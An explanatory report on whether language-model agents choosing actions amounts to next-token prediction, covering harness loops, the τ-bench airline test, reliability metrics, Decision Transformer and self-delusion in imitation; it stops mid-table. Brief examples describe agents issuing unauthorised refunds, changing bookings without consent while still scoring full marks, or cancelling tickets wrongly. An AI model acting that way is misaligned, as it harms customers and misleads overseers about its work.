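# Is Choosing Actions Just Next-Token Prediction? What the Answer Implies for the Reliability of Language-Model Agents

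## How a language model takes actions

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots use language models to write answers. A language-model agent connects a model to a second program, which carries out some of the model's output as commands (to a database or web browser, for example) and feeds the results back to the model as text, in a loop. Companies use agents to edit software, gather information and deal with customers. The agent's commands are all text, and developers first train language models to predict text. This raises the question of whether choosing an action is just another prediction, and whether agents will become reliable as their predictions improve.

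### One rebooking, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test for customer-service agents that includes a simulated airline with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, a written policy on fares and bags, and tools with names such as `search_direct_flight`. Suppose a passenger of this airline is booked from Dallas to Los Angeles and wants to fly a day later.

The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from the airline's policy, a description of each tool and the passenger's message. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and the airline case follows the same steps. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are words and parts of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens, which the software converts back into text. That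 text is either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. In this case, the model requests `get_reservation_details` with the passenger's reservation number filled in. The harness detects the request, looks up the reservation, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.

With the reservation now in the prompt, the model's next tokens form a call to `search_direct_flight` for the new date. The harness returns a list of flights with prices and free seats. This time the model writes a message to the passenger, offering the afternoon flight and asking for confirmation. Once the passenger agrees, the model generates a call to `update_reservation_flights` to change the booking, the harness returns the new record as text, and the model confirms the change in a last message. Bolin points out that in Codex, each prompt begins with the previous one, unaltered. Because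 a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute when the total passes a threshold.

The model produced only text, and the harness used that text to operate the airline's database. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), an analysis of agents' errors on the same test, says the agent "generates the tokens signifying which tools are to be invoked". The result also depends on the harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. The guide also distinguishes the trajectory (the complete record of one attempt, with all its messages, tool calls and results) from the outcome (the state of the world when the attempt ends). A trajectory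 can end with a message confirming a change even though the database still holds the old booking.

### Prediction, policy and reward

The model writes `update_reservation_flights` one token at a time. At each position it gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, a selection rule picks one (by weighted chance, or by taking the likeliest), and the chosen token joins the text on which the next probabilities depend. This is autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given all the text before it:

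P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model that gives probabilities to tokens therefore already gives a probability to every tool call it could make.

Next-token prediction is a way of training a language model. Developers take recorded text and, at each position, measure the model's log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. For example, if the text records a human clerk's session, the next token might be part of the afternoon flight's number. A model that gave this token a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 (using natural logarithms), and a model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss.

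A model achieves the lowest average log loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If clerks with the same information choose the afternoon flight 60 per cent of the time and the evening flight otherwise, a model that assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average loss, 0.98, even if the afternoon flight is always the better choice.

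Decision theory describes the same events using policies and Markov decision processes. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. With the list of flights on the page, for example, it might give a probability of 0.7 to asking the passenger to choose, 0.2 to changing the booking straight away and 0.1 to passing the case to a human. (This is different from the airline's policy, meaning its written rules.) A Markov decision process is the standard way to describe the situations. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number for how good a step was. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything about the past that affects the future.

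*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in terms of states, actions and transitions. The state is all the text so far, because the latest word alone carries too little of the history. The action is the next token, and the transition just adds that token to the text. Under this description, a language model is already a policy.

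Environments execute a command only once it is complete, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, so the dozens of tokens in the rebooking agent's call to `update_reservation_flights` amount to a single action in the airline's system. One can therefore count an agent's steps in tokens or in commands, and the two counts differ widely. The model also does not write all of the text in its context. It wrote the search request, but the airline's system returned the list of flights. *Agent-R1* (2025) accordingly holds that an agent's context must include earlier turns and the environment's feedback. That feedback comes from a database, and the process is called partially observable because the agent can see the database only through its tools. If another customer takes the last seat a second after the search, the model's context still lists that seat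 as available.

Behaviour cloning learns a policy's probabilities by predicting an expert's recorded actions. For example, developers might collect ten thousand sessions by human clerks and train the model to lower its log loss on what the clerks did. Chan and colleagues class pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, as behaviour cloning, as do Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. In pre-training the "expert" is whoever wrote the text, but the mathematics is the same.

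Reinforcement learning trains the policy on rewards for its own actions. The model attempts the rebooking itself, and a program scores the attempt. Yao and colleagues use this kind of score in their test. The agent gets 1 if the final database matches the single correct outcome and its messages contain the information the passenger needed, and 0 otherwise. They concede that a score of 1 does not guarantee that the agent handled the session properly, since it could make the right change without first getting the passenger's consent.

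The policy gradient, a simple form of reinforcement learning, has a formula that looks very much like the one for behaviour cloning. *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, a survey by Wen, Lin and colleagues (2023), uses π(a | s) for the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s, and G for the return, which is the total reward that follows, usually with later rewards counting for less.

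| Method | Quantity to maximise, on average | Source of the states and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | log π(a \| s) | The expert's record |
| Policy gradient | log π(a \| s) × G | The policy's own attempts |

Both methods raise the probabilities of tokens. Cloning raises the probability of whatever the clerk did, while the policy gradient raises the probability of what the model did, in proportion to the reward. If the reward is 0 or 1, a failed attempt, such as one that left the passenger on the wrong plane, contributes nothing in this simple form. Reinforcement learning also needs fresh data at every round, a drawback that Wen and colleagues stress, because the model's attempts change as its policy changes. The clerks' sessions used for cloning stay fixed throughout training.

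### Three things called scaling

People who expect scale to make agents reliable may mean different kinds of scaling. A developer can scale next-token training by using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more recorded text and more computation. For the airline, this would mean a bigger model trained on more text of every kind, including clerks' sessions. A developer can also scale reinforcement learning by having the model attempt many more rebookings in a simulated airline and training it on the scores. Or an operator can leave the model unchanged and use more computation when it runs, either by having the model write longer reasoning before it calls `update_reservation_flights` or by having the harness collect five draft plans and keep one.

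In this report, "scaling alone" means increasing next-token training on recorded data, with no training on the model's own actions. It includes extra training on clerks' sessions, because the clerks chose the actions, but excludes practice in the imitation airline, where the model chooses them. Zhang and colleagues describe a sequence in which developers pre-train a model on static text, refine it on human demonstrations and then optimise it against reward functions. A developer may enlarge any of these stages between releases, so if a new commercial model rebooks flights better than its predecessor, that result alone does not show which kind of scaling caused the improvement.

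### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Capability is whether an agent can do a task, while reliability is whether it does the task every time and whether its failures are mild. Testers usually report pass@1, the chance of success in one run, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all of k runs of the same task succeed. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents, still uses it for airline and retail tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the working solution, and so it rewards extra computation at the time of use. It suits flight bookings less well, because a passenger gains little if only one of five attempts is right.

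Anthropic calculates that if each run succeeds with probability 0.75, three runs all succeed with probability 0.75³, or about 42 per cent. This calculation works for a single task, but not for an agent's average score across different tasks. Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 75 per cent across four kinds of fare. Agent A succeeds at random three times in four on every kind, so its pass^3 is 42 per cent. Agent B always succeeds on three kinds and always fails on the fourth, so its pass^3 is 75 per cent, and its pass^k stays at 75 per cent however large k becomes. An airline could send the fourth kind to its human staff and let agent B handle the rest, but it couldn't do the same with agent A, which fails at random on every kind.

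Testers don't know an agent's true success rate on a task, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, Yao and colleagues divide the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to pick k from all n, then average over tasks. A rebooking task with 6 successes in 8 runs scores 20/56, or about 36 per cent, for k = 3. Cubing the observed success rate of 75 per cent instead would, on average, overestimate pass^3.

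Pass^k doesn't measure how bad failures are or whether they were predictable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw a fuller list of criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They assess whether an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions (consistency), whether it copes when a tool times out or a passenger words the request differently (robustness), whether its stated confidence matches its success (predictability), and how much damage it does when it fails (safety). An agent that cancels the old ticket before discovering that the new flight is full does more damage than one that finds no free seat and passes the case to a human. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters.

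They also distinguish reliability from capability, since a highly capable system can be erratic and a less capable one can be dependable within its limits. How reliable an agent needs to be depends on who checks its work. They say an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a clerk who reads each change before it takes effect, yet be unacceptable when it works unattended.

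It is trivially true that an agent's actions are tokens, because the model produced every action in the rebooking token by token and would have done so whatever its training. The stronger, disputed claim is that skill in choosing actions is nothing more than skill in predicting what comes next in recorded data. Whether this claim is true doesn't settle whether agents will be reliable. Someone could accept it and still doubt that better prediction will ever turn an agent that succeeds three times in four into one that an airline can leave alone with its customers, or reject it and still expect dependable agents. People who accept the claim and trust in scale disagree both with those who deny that predicting an agent amounts to choosing well and with those who think a model becomes an agent only through training on outcomes.

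## The case that choosing actions is next-token prediction

An airline's log of a rebooking session has the same form as any other text. It records the passenger's messages, the clerk's commands and the database's output, and can include a score for the session. Proponents of the strongest version of this view say that actions, observations and rewards are simply more tokens to predict, so a developer who wants an agent should add such logs to the training data. They concede that reinforcement learning may teach a given task better. But a model also trained on a great deal of other text has knowledge that a specialised learner lacks, such as what passengers mean by "the red-eye", and on short tasks this may outweigh that advantage.

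One proponent used this view to forecast that within six to twelve months, many teams inside Google would be using language models for short sequences of tasks, and that longer sequences would follow as the models improved. At the time, the usual example of an agent was Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that ran a language model in a loop. Outsiders can't easily check the part about Google, but the broader forecast was right. Companies now use agents such as Codex, whose sessions can run so long that the harness has to shorten the history. This is weak evidence for the view because developers also use reinforcement learning, as in the sequence of stages that Zhang and colleagues describe. Better evidence comes from the mathematics and from experiments in which researchers trained agents only on recorded data.

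### Cloning inside a log

Take a short session in which the passenger's first message, o₁, already names the new flight and consents to the change. The clerk needs three commands. Command a₁ looks up the reservation, and the database returns the record, o₂. Command a₂ searches for flights on the new date, and the database returns a list, o₃. Command a₃ changes the booking. The rule that splits the probability of a text into one factor per token also works for larger pieces, so the probability of the rest of the session, given the passenger's message, is

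P(a₁, o₂, a₂, o₃, a₃ | o₁) = P(a₁ | o₁) × P(o₂ | o₁, a₁) × P(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) × P(o₃ | o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂) × P(a₃ | o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, o₃)

Three of these factors are probabilities of actions given everything that came before, which is what a policy provides. The other two describe how the database responds. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, as in this example with invented probabilities (those of real records would be far smaller, since each record contains many tokens):

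| Entry in the log | Model's probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| a₁: look up the reservation | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| o₂: the reservation record | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| a₂: search for flights | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| o₃: the list of flights | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| a₃: change the booking | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Whole session | 0.0000072 | 11.84 |

The three commands contribute 1.02 to the total, the same loss that behaviour cloning would measure on this session. A model that learns to predict the whole log therefore also learns the clerk's policy.

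The sum holds for any model and any log, but a lower total loss doesn't necessarily bring better actions. Suppose further training raises the probability of the flight list from 0.001 to 0.01. The loss falls by 2.30, more than twice the reduction from predicting all three commands with certainty. A developer who watched only the total would see a clear improvement, although the agent still chose its commands exactly as before. Developers can leave the observations out of the loss, which turns the training into behaviour cloning, but the model then gets less training in predicting what the database will return. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every factor, it wouldn't matter whether they left the observations out.

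### Text as a series of decisions

Next-token prediction on logs includes behaviour cloning, and next-token prediction in general is also, in a sense, a kind of behaviour cloning. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) formalise the second claim in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They use the token-level process that Chan and colleagues describe, in which each token is an action and the state is the text so far. The starting state is a context, such as a prompt. The expert is whoever wrote the training text, and the expert's policy gives the true probability of each next token.

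With n recorded sequences of H tokens each, next-token prediction chooses the policy π, out of all those the model can represent, that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ Σₕ log π(token h of sequence i | context i and the tokens before h)

In the token-level process, each term is the log-probability of an expert's recorded action in a recorded state, so the objective is the same as that of behaviour cloning. Rohatgi and colleagues note that it amounts to maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that gives the recorded sequences the highest probability.

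These two relationships concern different environments. The airline's database writes part of the log, so cloning the clerk is only part of predicting the log. In the token-level process, the writer produces everything after the context, and the environment only stores it. This difference matters if a developer trains a model on the airline's log as plain text, because the model then learns to write the list of flights as well as the clerk's commands. The harness has to stop the model at the end of each command and insert the database's real reply. Otherwise the model would write a plausible list of its own, perhaps with flights that don't exist, and then try to book one.

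An agent is a perfect clone of the clerk if its probabilities match the clerk's in every situation. The database responds to a command in the same way whoever sends it, so if the log contains everything the clerk relied on, a perfect clone's sessions will have the same distribution as the clerk's. Its average score will then be the same on any measure, but it will also fail to apply a fare rule as often as the clerk does. The objective contains no reward, and Rohatgi and colleagues treat the measure of quality as unknown to the learner. Real clones are imperfect, and the theorems on how far they drift from the expert depend on whether the model can represent the expert exactly.

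Some proponents go further and describe choice as a kind of prediction. On this account, an action is a prediction that comes true because the agent makes it, and a goal is an outcome that the agent predicts and that depends on its own actions. For example, the model predicts that the text continues with a call to `update_reservation_flights`, the harness carries out the call, and the booking changes. The account is coherent, but accuracy isn't enough to determine which prediction the agent should make. If the model had predicted a cancellation, the harness would have cancelled the ticket, and that prediction would also have come true. The model gives the change a higher probability because of its training data and any further training.

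### Asking for a high score

If the logs include scores, a model can do better than copy the average clerk. Suppose there are 100 similar sessions. In 60 of them the clerk changed the booking without asking for consent, and 15 of those ended well. In the other 40 the clerk asked first, and 30 ended well. A plain clone asks first 40 per cent of the time and succeeds in 45 per cent of sessions. Suppose the developer instead writes the final score at the start of each log before training. The clerk asked first in 30 of the 45 successful sessions, so a model given a score of 1 at the start will ask first two times in three. If the clerks' choices did not depend on how difficult each passenger's case was, this model will succeed about 58 per cent of the time.

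The improvement comes from prediction with one more piece of information in the context, without any practice. The agent still does worse than it would under the best policy, always asking first, which would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Always taking the most likely action would match the best policy in this example, but not in every case.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a system on this idea in *Decision Transformer*, using the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Each step of a recorded game becomes three entries in a sequence: the total reward still to come (the return-to-go), the state and the action. The researchers call these entries tokens, though a state may be an image or a list of measurements rather than text. At the start of a new game, the user enters a desired return. The model then chooses an action, the program subtracts any reward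 from the desired return, and the process repeats. In training, the model learns to predict only the actions, not the whole log, because the researchers found no benefit in having it predict states and returns too. The system therefore learns to imitate the recorded actions, given the return that followed them.

The team tested it on four Atari games using fixed recordings of 500,000 steps, 1 per cent of what an earlier reinforcement-learning agent had experienced in training. They compared it with plain behaviour cloning and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a form of reinforcement learning that estimates each action's long-run value from fixed data. They scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer's performance.

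| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Chen and colleagues describe Decision Transformer as competitive with CQL on three of the four games, but the evidence that it beats CQL is weak. On Breakout, its score varied by 97.5 points either way over three training runs, which is more than its margin over CQL. On Qbert it scored far below CQL and no better than plain cloning, and on Seaquest every method was close to random play. The results were stronger on simulated robots that walk, run or hop. On a scale where 100 is an expert's score, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over nine combinations of robot and dataset, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for plain cloning.

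The Decision Transformer paper tested whether the model needs the desired score, or whether discarding the bad recordings is enough, by cloning only the best part of the data. On simulated robots with recordings from mediocre or still-learning agents, cloning the top 10 per cent gave a reported average of 56.7, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer. So a simple filter did as well when there was plenty of data, though a developer has to try out the resulting agents in the environment to choose the right percentage. On Atari, the same filter reduced the Pong score to 2.5. This gives some support to the idea that a model learns a task better from play at every level of skill than from only the best play, although the filter also left it with a tenth of the data.

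In another test, Key-to-Door, the agent passes through three rooms. It gets a reward at the door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. The training data came from agents moving at random, which succeeded about 3 per cent of the time. Trained on 10,000 of these attempts, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time, CQL 13.3 per cent and plain cloning 1.6 per cent. Cloning only the successful attempts worked as well as Decision Transformer, at 95.1 per cent.

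This is the best evidence that prediction can produce a skill that none of the recorded agents had. But the method needs some attempts to succeed by luck, as roughly 300 of the 10,000 must have done here. A task with dozens of steps might yield no lucky successes, and the model would then have no high-scoring examples to learn from.

Conditioning on a score also worked well when the reward came late, as in a customer-service session scored only at the end. The researchers took a dataset for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and moved all the reward to the last step of each recording. CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's fell only from 107.6 to 107.3.

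Two further findings are relevant to language models, which learn from writers of every skill level. When the researchers varied the desired return given in the model's context, the agent's actual return followed it closely in several tasks, so the same trained model can play well or badly depending on that number. When they cut the context in Pong from 50 steps to one, the score fell from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that the recent history lets the model identify which of the recorded players it is continuing.

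A desired score can mislead a model when luck decides the outcome, and Chen and colleagues leave chance-driven environments to later work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls trajectory stitching, which means joining the good parts of different recordings, "the central limitation" of these methods. One clerk may find the right flight and then charge the wrong fare, while another starts with the wrong reservation but handles the fare correctly. An agent that could stitch would combine the first clerk's search with the second clerk's payment, even if no session in the log went well from start to finish.

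### One model for 41 games

Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each Atari game. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a single model on 41 games, which is closer to how developers train language models on many kinds of text at once. They cut each screen image into 36 patches and turned the returns, actions and rewards into discrete tokens, so four frames of play became 156 tokens. The training data held 4.1 billion steps, or almost 160 billion tokens, recorded from agents at every stage of learning. The model learned to predict the next return, action and reward with the same loss that language models use. It did not learn to predict the next image, which would have needed a larger model.

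Because the recordings included so much poor play, copying them directly would not give expert play reliably. Lee and colleagues changed how the model generates actions and left the training alone. At each step, the program first picks a return R, using the model's own probabilities plus a bonus for high returns:

log P(R | the game so far) + κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

Here R_low and R_high are the ends of the range of returns, and κ, set to 10 in the paper, controls the size of the bonus. The result is a return that is high but still fairly likely under the model. The model then predicts the action that goes with that return, so the user doesn't have to guess a suitable target for each game.

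The model predicts what players do when they go on to score well, but the preference for scoring well comes from the researchers' bonus formula. In the earlier system, it came from the user, who typed in a desired return. People who say that choosing actions is prediction can reply that the formula is a single line and that all the skill lies in the model. That fairly describes where the skill comes from, but the agent still needs something besides prediction to direct that skill toward a goal.

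The model played better overall than the recordings it learned from, scoring 126 per cent of human level against their 101 per cent, averaged over the middle half of the games' scores. Agents trained on a single game did better than the model. Among agents that played all the games, the model came first and a reinforcement-learning agent that had practised on them came second, but the two used different kinds of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Lee and colleagues also report that among models of 10 million to 200 million parameters, the larger ones played better, and that the model adapted quickly to games it had not seen in training. They trained each model only once because of the cost, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

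This is the most direct support among these experiments for the claim about scale, since bigger models played better after training on recorded data alone. But reinforcement-learning agents had to practise each game for a hundred million steps to produce the recordings, and the transformer learned from what those agents found by exploring. Once an agent can do something, however it learned, someone can record it and train another model to predict its actions. So next-token prediction can pass on almost any skill, but that doesn't show it could have discovered the skill. An airline that wanted to copy the Atari result would need a very large number of scored sessions covering both good and bad service, and would have to get them from clerks or from agents trained in another way.

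### Actions that are not words

Software commands are already text, and Atari actions come from a short list of joystick moves. A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities, such as the force to apply at a joint, so a developer has to decide whether to turn them into tokens. The Trajectory Transformer, which appeared at about the same time as Decision Transformer, does turn them into tokens. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) explains that the model divides each dimension of its input into discrete values, maps these to tokens, and picks actions with beam search, which extends several promising sequences in parallel and drops the weaker ones. The Trajectory Transformer also predicts states and returns, so it comes closer than Decision Transformer to modelling the whole log.

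For robots, Decision Transformer outputs the numbers directly, and training penalises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The model is still predicting an expert's actions, but not predicting tokens as a language model does, because it outputs a single value rather than a probability for each option. The difference can affect behaviour. If half of the recorded robots steer left around a pillar and half steer right, the value with the lowest average squared error is in the middle, which sends the robot into the pillar. A model that outputs tokens can give each side a probability of one half and then pick one.

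Rohatgi and colleagues use "next-token prediction" for any training method that adds up a loss for each step, which would include this one. Under that broad definition, almost all imitation learning counts as next-token prediction, so the claim is easier to defend. But evidence from language models supports the claim less well, because it comes from training with log loss on discrete tokens, and the choice of loss affects how errors grow over long sequences.

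### Does predicting actions teach a model about the world?

A common doubt about cloning is that a model might learn which action usually follows which without tracking the situation. Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*. They used BabyAI, a simulated grid where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the grey key", and defined the training task as predicting the next action token given the instruction, the current state and the history. A small transformer learned to predict a bot's moves from a million of its successful attempts.

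In one version, the researchers hid the grid after the first step, so the model had to choose each move from the starting layout, the instruction and the moves so far. They then trained a second, simpler network, called a probe, to read the agent's current position from the transformer's internal activity. The probe was right 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.2 per cent on a transformer with random, untrained weights. Training on actions had therefore led the model to keep track of a position it could not see. Yun and colleagues also report that this model completed tasks about as well as one that saw every intermediate state.

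The model's record of its surroundings was less complete. When the probe had to identify the type of object in every cell of the grid, it scored 64.4, below the 82.2 achieved by assuming that nothing had moved since the start. For the cells next to the agent, the probe scored 75.2 and the assumption scored 39.8. This pattern fits a model that keeps the information it needs for its next move and loses some of the rest. The test was also a little easier than it sounds. The model had learned too little when the researchers hid everything after the start, so they also showed it the final state in half of its training, though never during evaluation.

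The result is evidence against the idea that a model trained to predict actions can learn only surface patterns. In the environment tested, however, the starting layout and the agent's moves fully determine every later state, so a model could work out its position without looking again. The rebooking agent has a harder task because the database can change while it works. It has to learn when to rerun the search, and it can learn this from clerks' logs only if the clerks also reran their searches.

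## The case that predicting an agent is not choosing well

A perfect clone of the airline's clerk would serve passengers as well as the clerk does, as long as the log contains everything the clerk relied on. Real logs leave things out, such as a notice the clerk read on another screen, a phone call, or a memory of the passenger from the week before. Critics of the prediction view say a model trained on such a log can predict the clerk as accurately as the log allows and still act badly once a harness carries out its predictions. They describe a similar failure when the log is complete but comes from people of very different ability.

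In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trace both failures to the structure of the data. They argue that the model predicts the records correctly, so a larger model trained on more of the same records would fail in the same way. If they are right, scaling alone can't make agents reliable on the affected tasks. The mathematics behind the claim is sound, but it is much less clear how many real tasks are affected.

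### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Douglas and colleagues illustrate the first failure with a stock trader. The stock is about to rise half the time and fall the other half. The trader knows which, from intuition or a private source, so she buys before every rise, sells before every fall and always makes a profit. The record contains only her trades and profits.

A model trained on this record predicts that she is equally likely to buy or sell, which is the best anyone could do without knowing what she knows. It also learns that a profit follows every trade, because one always does in the record. If the model then does the trading itself, it buys or sells at random and predicts a profit with certainty, although the real chance of one is a half.

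The error comes from using the wrong probability. When the trader buys, her purchase reveals that the stock was about to rise, as Bayes' rule shows:

P(rise | buy) = P(buy | rise) × P(rise) / P(buy) = 1 × ½ / ½ = 1

This is conditioning on the action, and it gives the right answer when she made the choice. When the model picks the purchase at random, the purchase has no connection with where the stock is heading. The right probability is then

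P(rise | do(buy)) = P(rise) = ½

The notation do(buy), from the study of causation, marks an intervention, which is an action that someone sets from outside, regardless of its usual causes. The stock's direction is a hidden confounder here because it influences both the trade and the profit but doesn't appear in the record.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion (Douglas and colleagues prefer "auto-suggestive delusion"). They argue that an agent should condition on what it observes but treat its own past actions as interventions. Ordinary next-token prediction cannot follow this rule, because the model processes a token the same way whether the model or the environment wrote it.

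In a single trade, the delusion doesn't make the choice any worse, because a coin toss was the best the model could do anyway. The damage comes when later choices depend on earlier ones. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best machine picks it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. An imitator that knows these habits, but not which machine is best, starts by giving each machine a probability of 0.20 of being the best. Suppose it pulls machine 3. Their numbers lead to the following probabilities that machine 3 is the best:

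| How the imitator treats its own pull | If machine 3 pays | If machine 3 pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Intervening | 0.43 | 0.08 |

Under conditioning, the probability rises even after a loss, because the imitator treats its own random pull as an expert's choice, which would be good evidence about the machine. The imitator then becomes more likely to pull machine 3 again, which adds more false evidence.

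Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty pulls for each method, with machine 1 as the best. In one conditioning run, the agent pulled machine 3 nineteen times and won on only five of its twenty pulls. In another it spent most of its pulls on machine 2, and in the third it found machine 1. In all three runs with intervention, the agent tried several machines early on and was pulling machine 1 almost every time by the end. Three runs are too few to estimate how often conditioning fails, but the probabilities in the table explain why it does.

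Language models can make a similar error with facts. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then sits in the context as if an informed writer had put it there, and the model's later text builds on it. For the airline, suppose that clerks waive the change fee only after seeing a storm notice on a separate screen. The log shows some clerks telling the passenger that the fee is waived and then always issuing the refund. An agent that can't see the notices will write the same sentence in about the same share of sessions, and then issue refunds that nobody authorised. (Self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes after earlier ones, is a separate problem, though the two could occur together.)

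More logs wouldn't help because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, even a dataset containing every possible sequence of actions and observations would still come from experts who knew the hidden fact. They propose counterfactual teaching instead. The agent takes its own action, then an expert who can see the hidden fact reveals what the right action would have been, and training penalises the agent for having given that action a low probability. The airline would need an experienced clerk available throughout training. They describe learning the same thing from recordings alone as an open problem, and say a solution would need assumptions about what the recordings leave out.

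### Retraining on the agent's own play

Douglas and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no expert. The model acts, a program records how the environment responded, and developers train the model on these records. In the stock example, half of the model's own trades lose money, so the retrained model correctly predicts that its trades will make money half the time. The model doesn't need access to the hidden fact, but its trades must have real outcomes, and the stock's direction must be independent of the model's choice.

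Training on the model's own text without real outcomes would have the opposite effect. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own output only confirms its delusions. An agent that practised rebooking by writing both the commands and the database's replies would keep generating replies that confirmed its fee waivers were valid.

Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The player flips one switch per turn, and the lock opens when the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, while the last five change. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 moves. The model, a small transformer, can learn the first ten digits from their games but not the last five. The researchers first trained it on expert games and then on games it had played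 itself, labelling each as a success or a failure. For comparison, they trained another model from scratch on random play.

They measured delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probability that the lock would open and the true probability. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is 0 when the two match. A model that was certain of success when the true chance was one in four would score 1.386.

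| Training data | Delusion measure | Padlocks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random games | not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining removed most of the delusion but hardly improved the success rate. This fits the theory, since practice corrected the model's predictions about its own actions without revealing the code. A less deluded agent could in principle open more locks by trying further settings when one fails, and Douglas and colleagues say that the retrained model can choose such strategies. The scores give little evidence that it does, since neither version did better than about 19 per cent. That is the success rate of an agent that sets the first ten switches correctly and then flips each of the other five once, which covers 6 of the 32 possible settings.

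An accurate probability of failure is still useful. An agent that predicts it may have set the wrong code can check the code or ask for help. The refund agent would benefit similarly from learning that its waivers are often invalid, provided someone records which refunds the airline later reversed.

The comparison with random play also supports the prediction view. The model learned ten digits from expert recordings, while random play almost never revealed them. Douglas and colleagues themselves recommend learning a task's structure from recordings first, then correcting the delusion with a little practice.

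### Planning for someone else's mistakes

The second failure can occur even when nothing is hidden. Douglas and colleagues call it predictor-policy incoherence, which means choosing an action as if the weaker agents in the training data would take the later actions. They introduce it with a three-round card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

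Suppose the training data comes from players who choose every card at random. After a first diamond, such a player wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which happens a quarter of the time. After a first heart, the player wins half the time. A model that predicts the first card of a winning game therefore gives diamond a probability of

P(diamond | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅛ / ⅜ = ⅓

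This is a perfect prediction about random players, most of whose wins did begin with a heart. But the agent built from the model doesn't play at random after a first diamond. In a winning game that began with a diamond, the model gives diamond a probability of 1 for both the second and third cards. The agent would therefore be certain to win if it started with a diamond, but it does so only a third of the time, because its first choice reflects how often random players lose after that start.

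Now retrain the model on the agent's own games and again ask for a win. A first diamond always leads to a win in these games, and a first heart still wins half the time, so the new probability of a first diamond is

(⅓ × 1) / (⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½) = ½

Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond relative to a heart:

| Player | Chance of a first diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 1/2 | 3/8 |
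| Model asked for a win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

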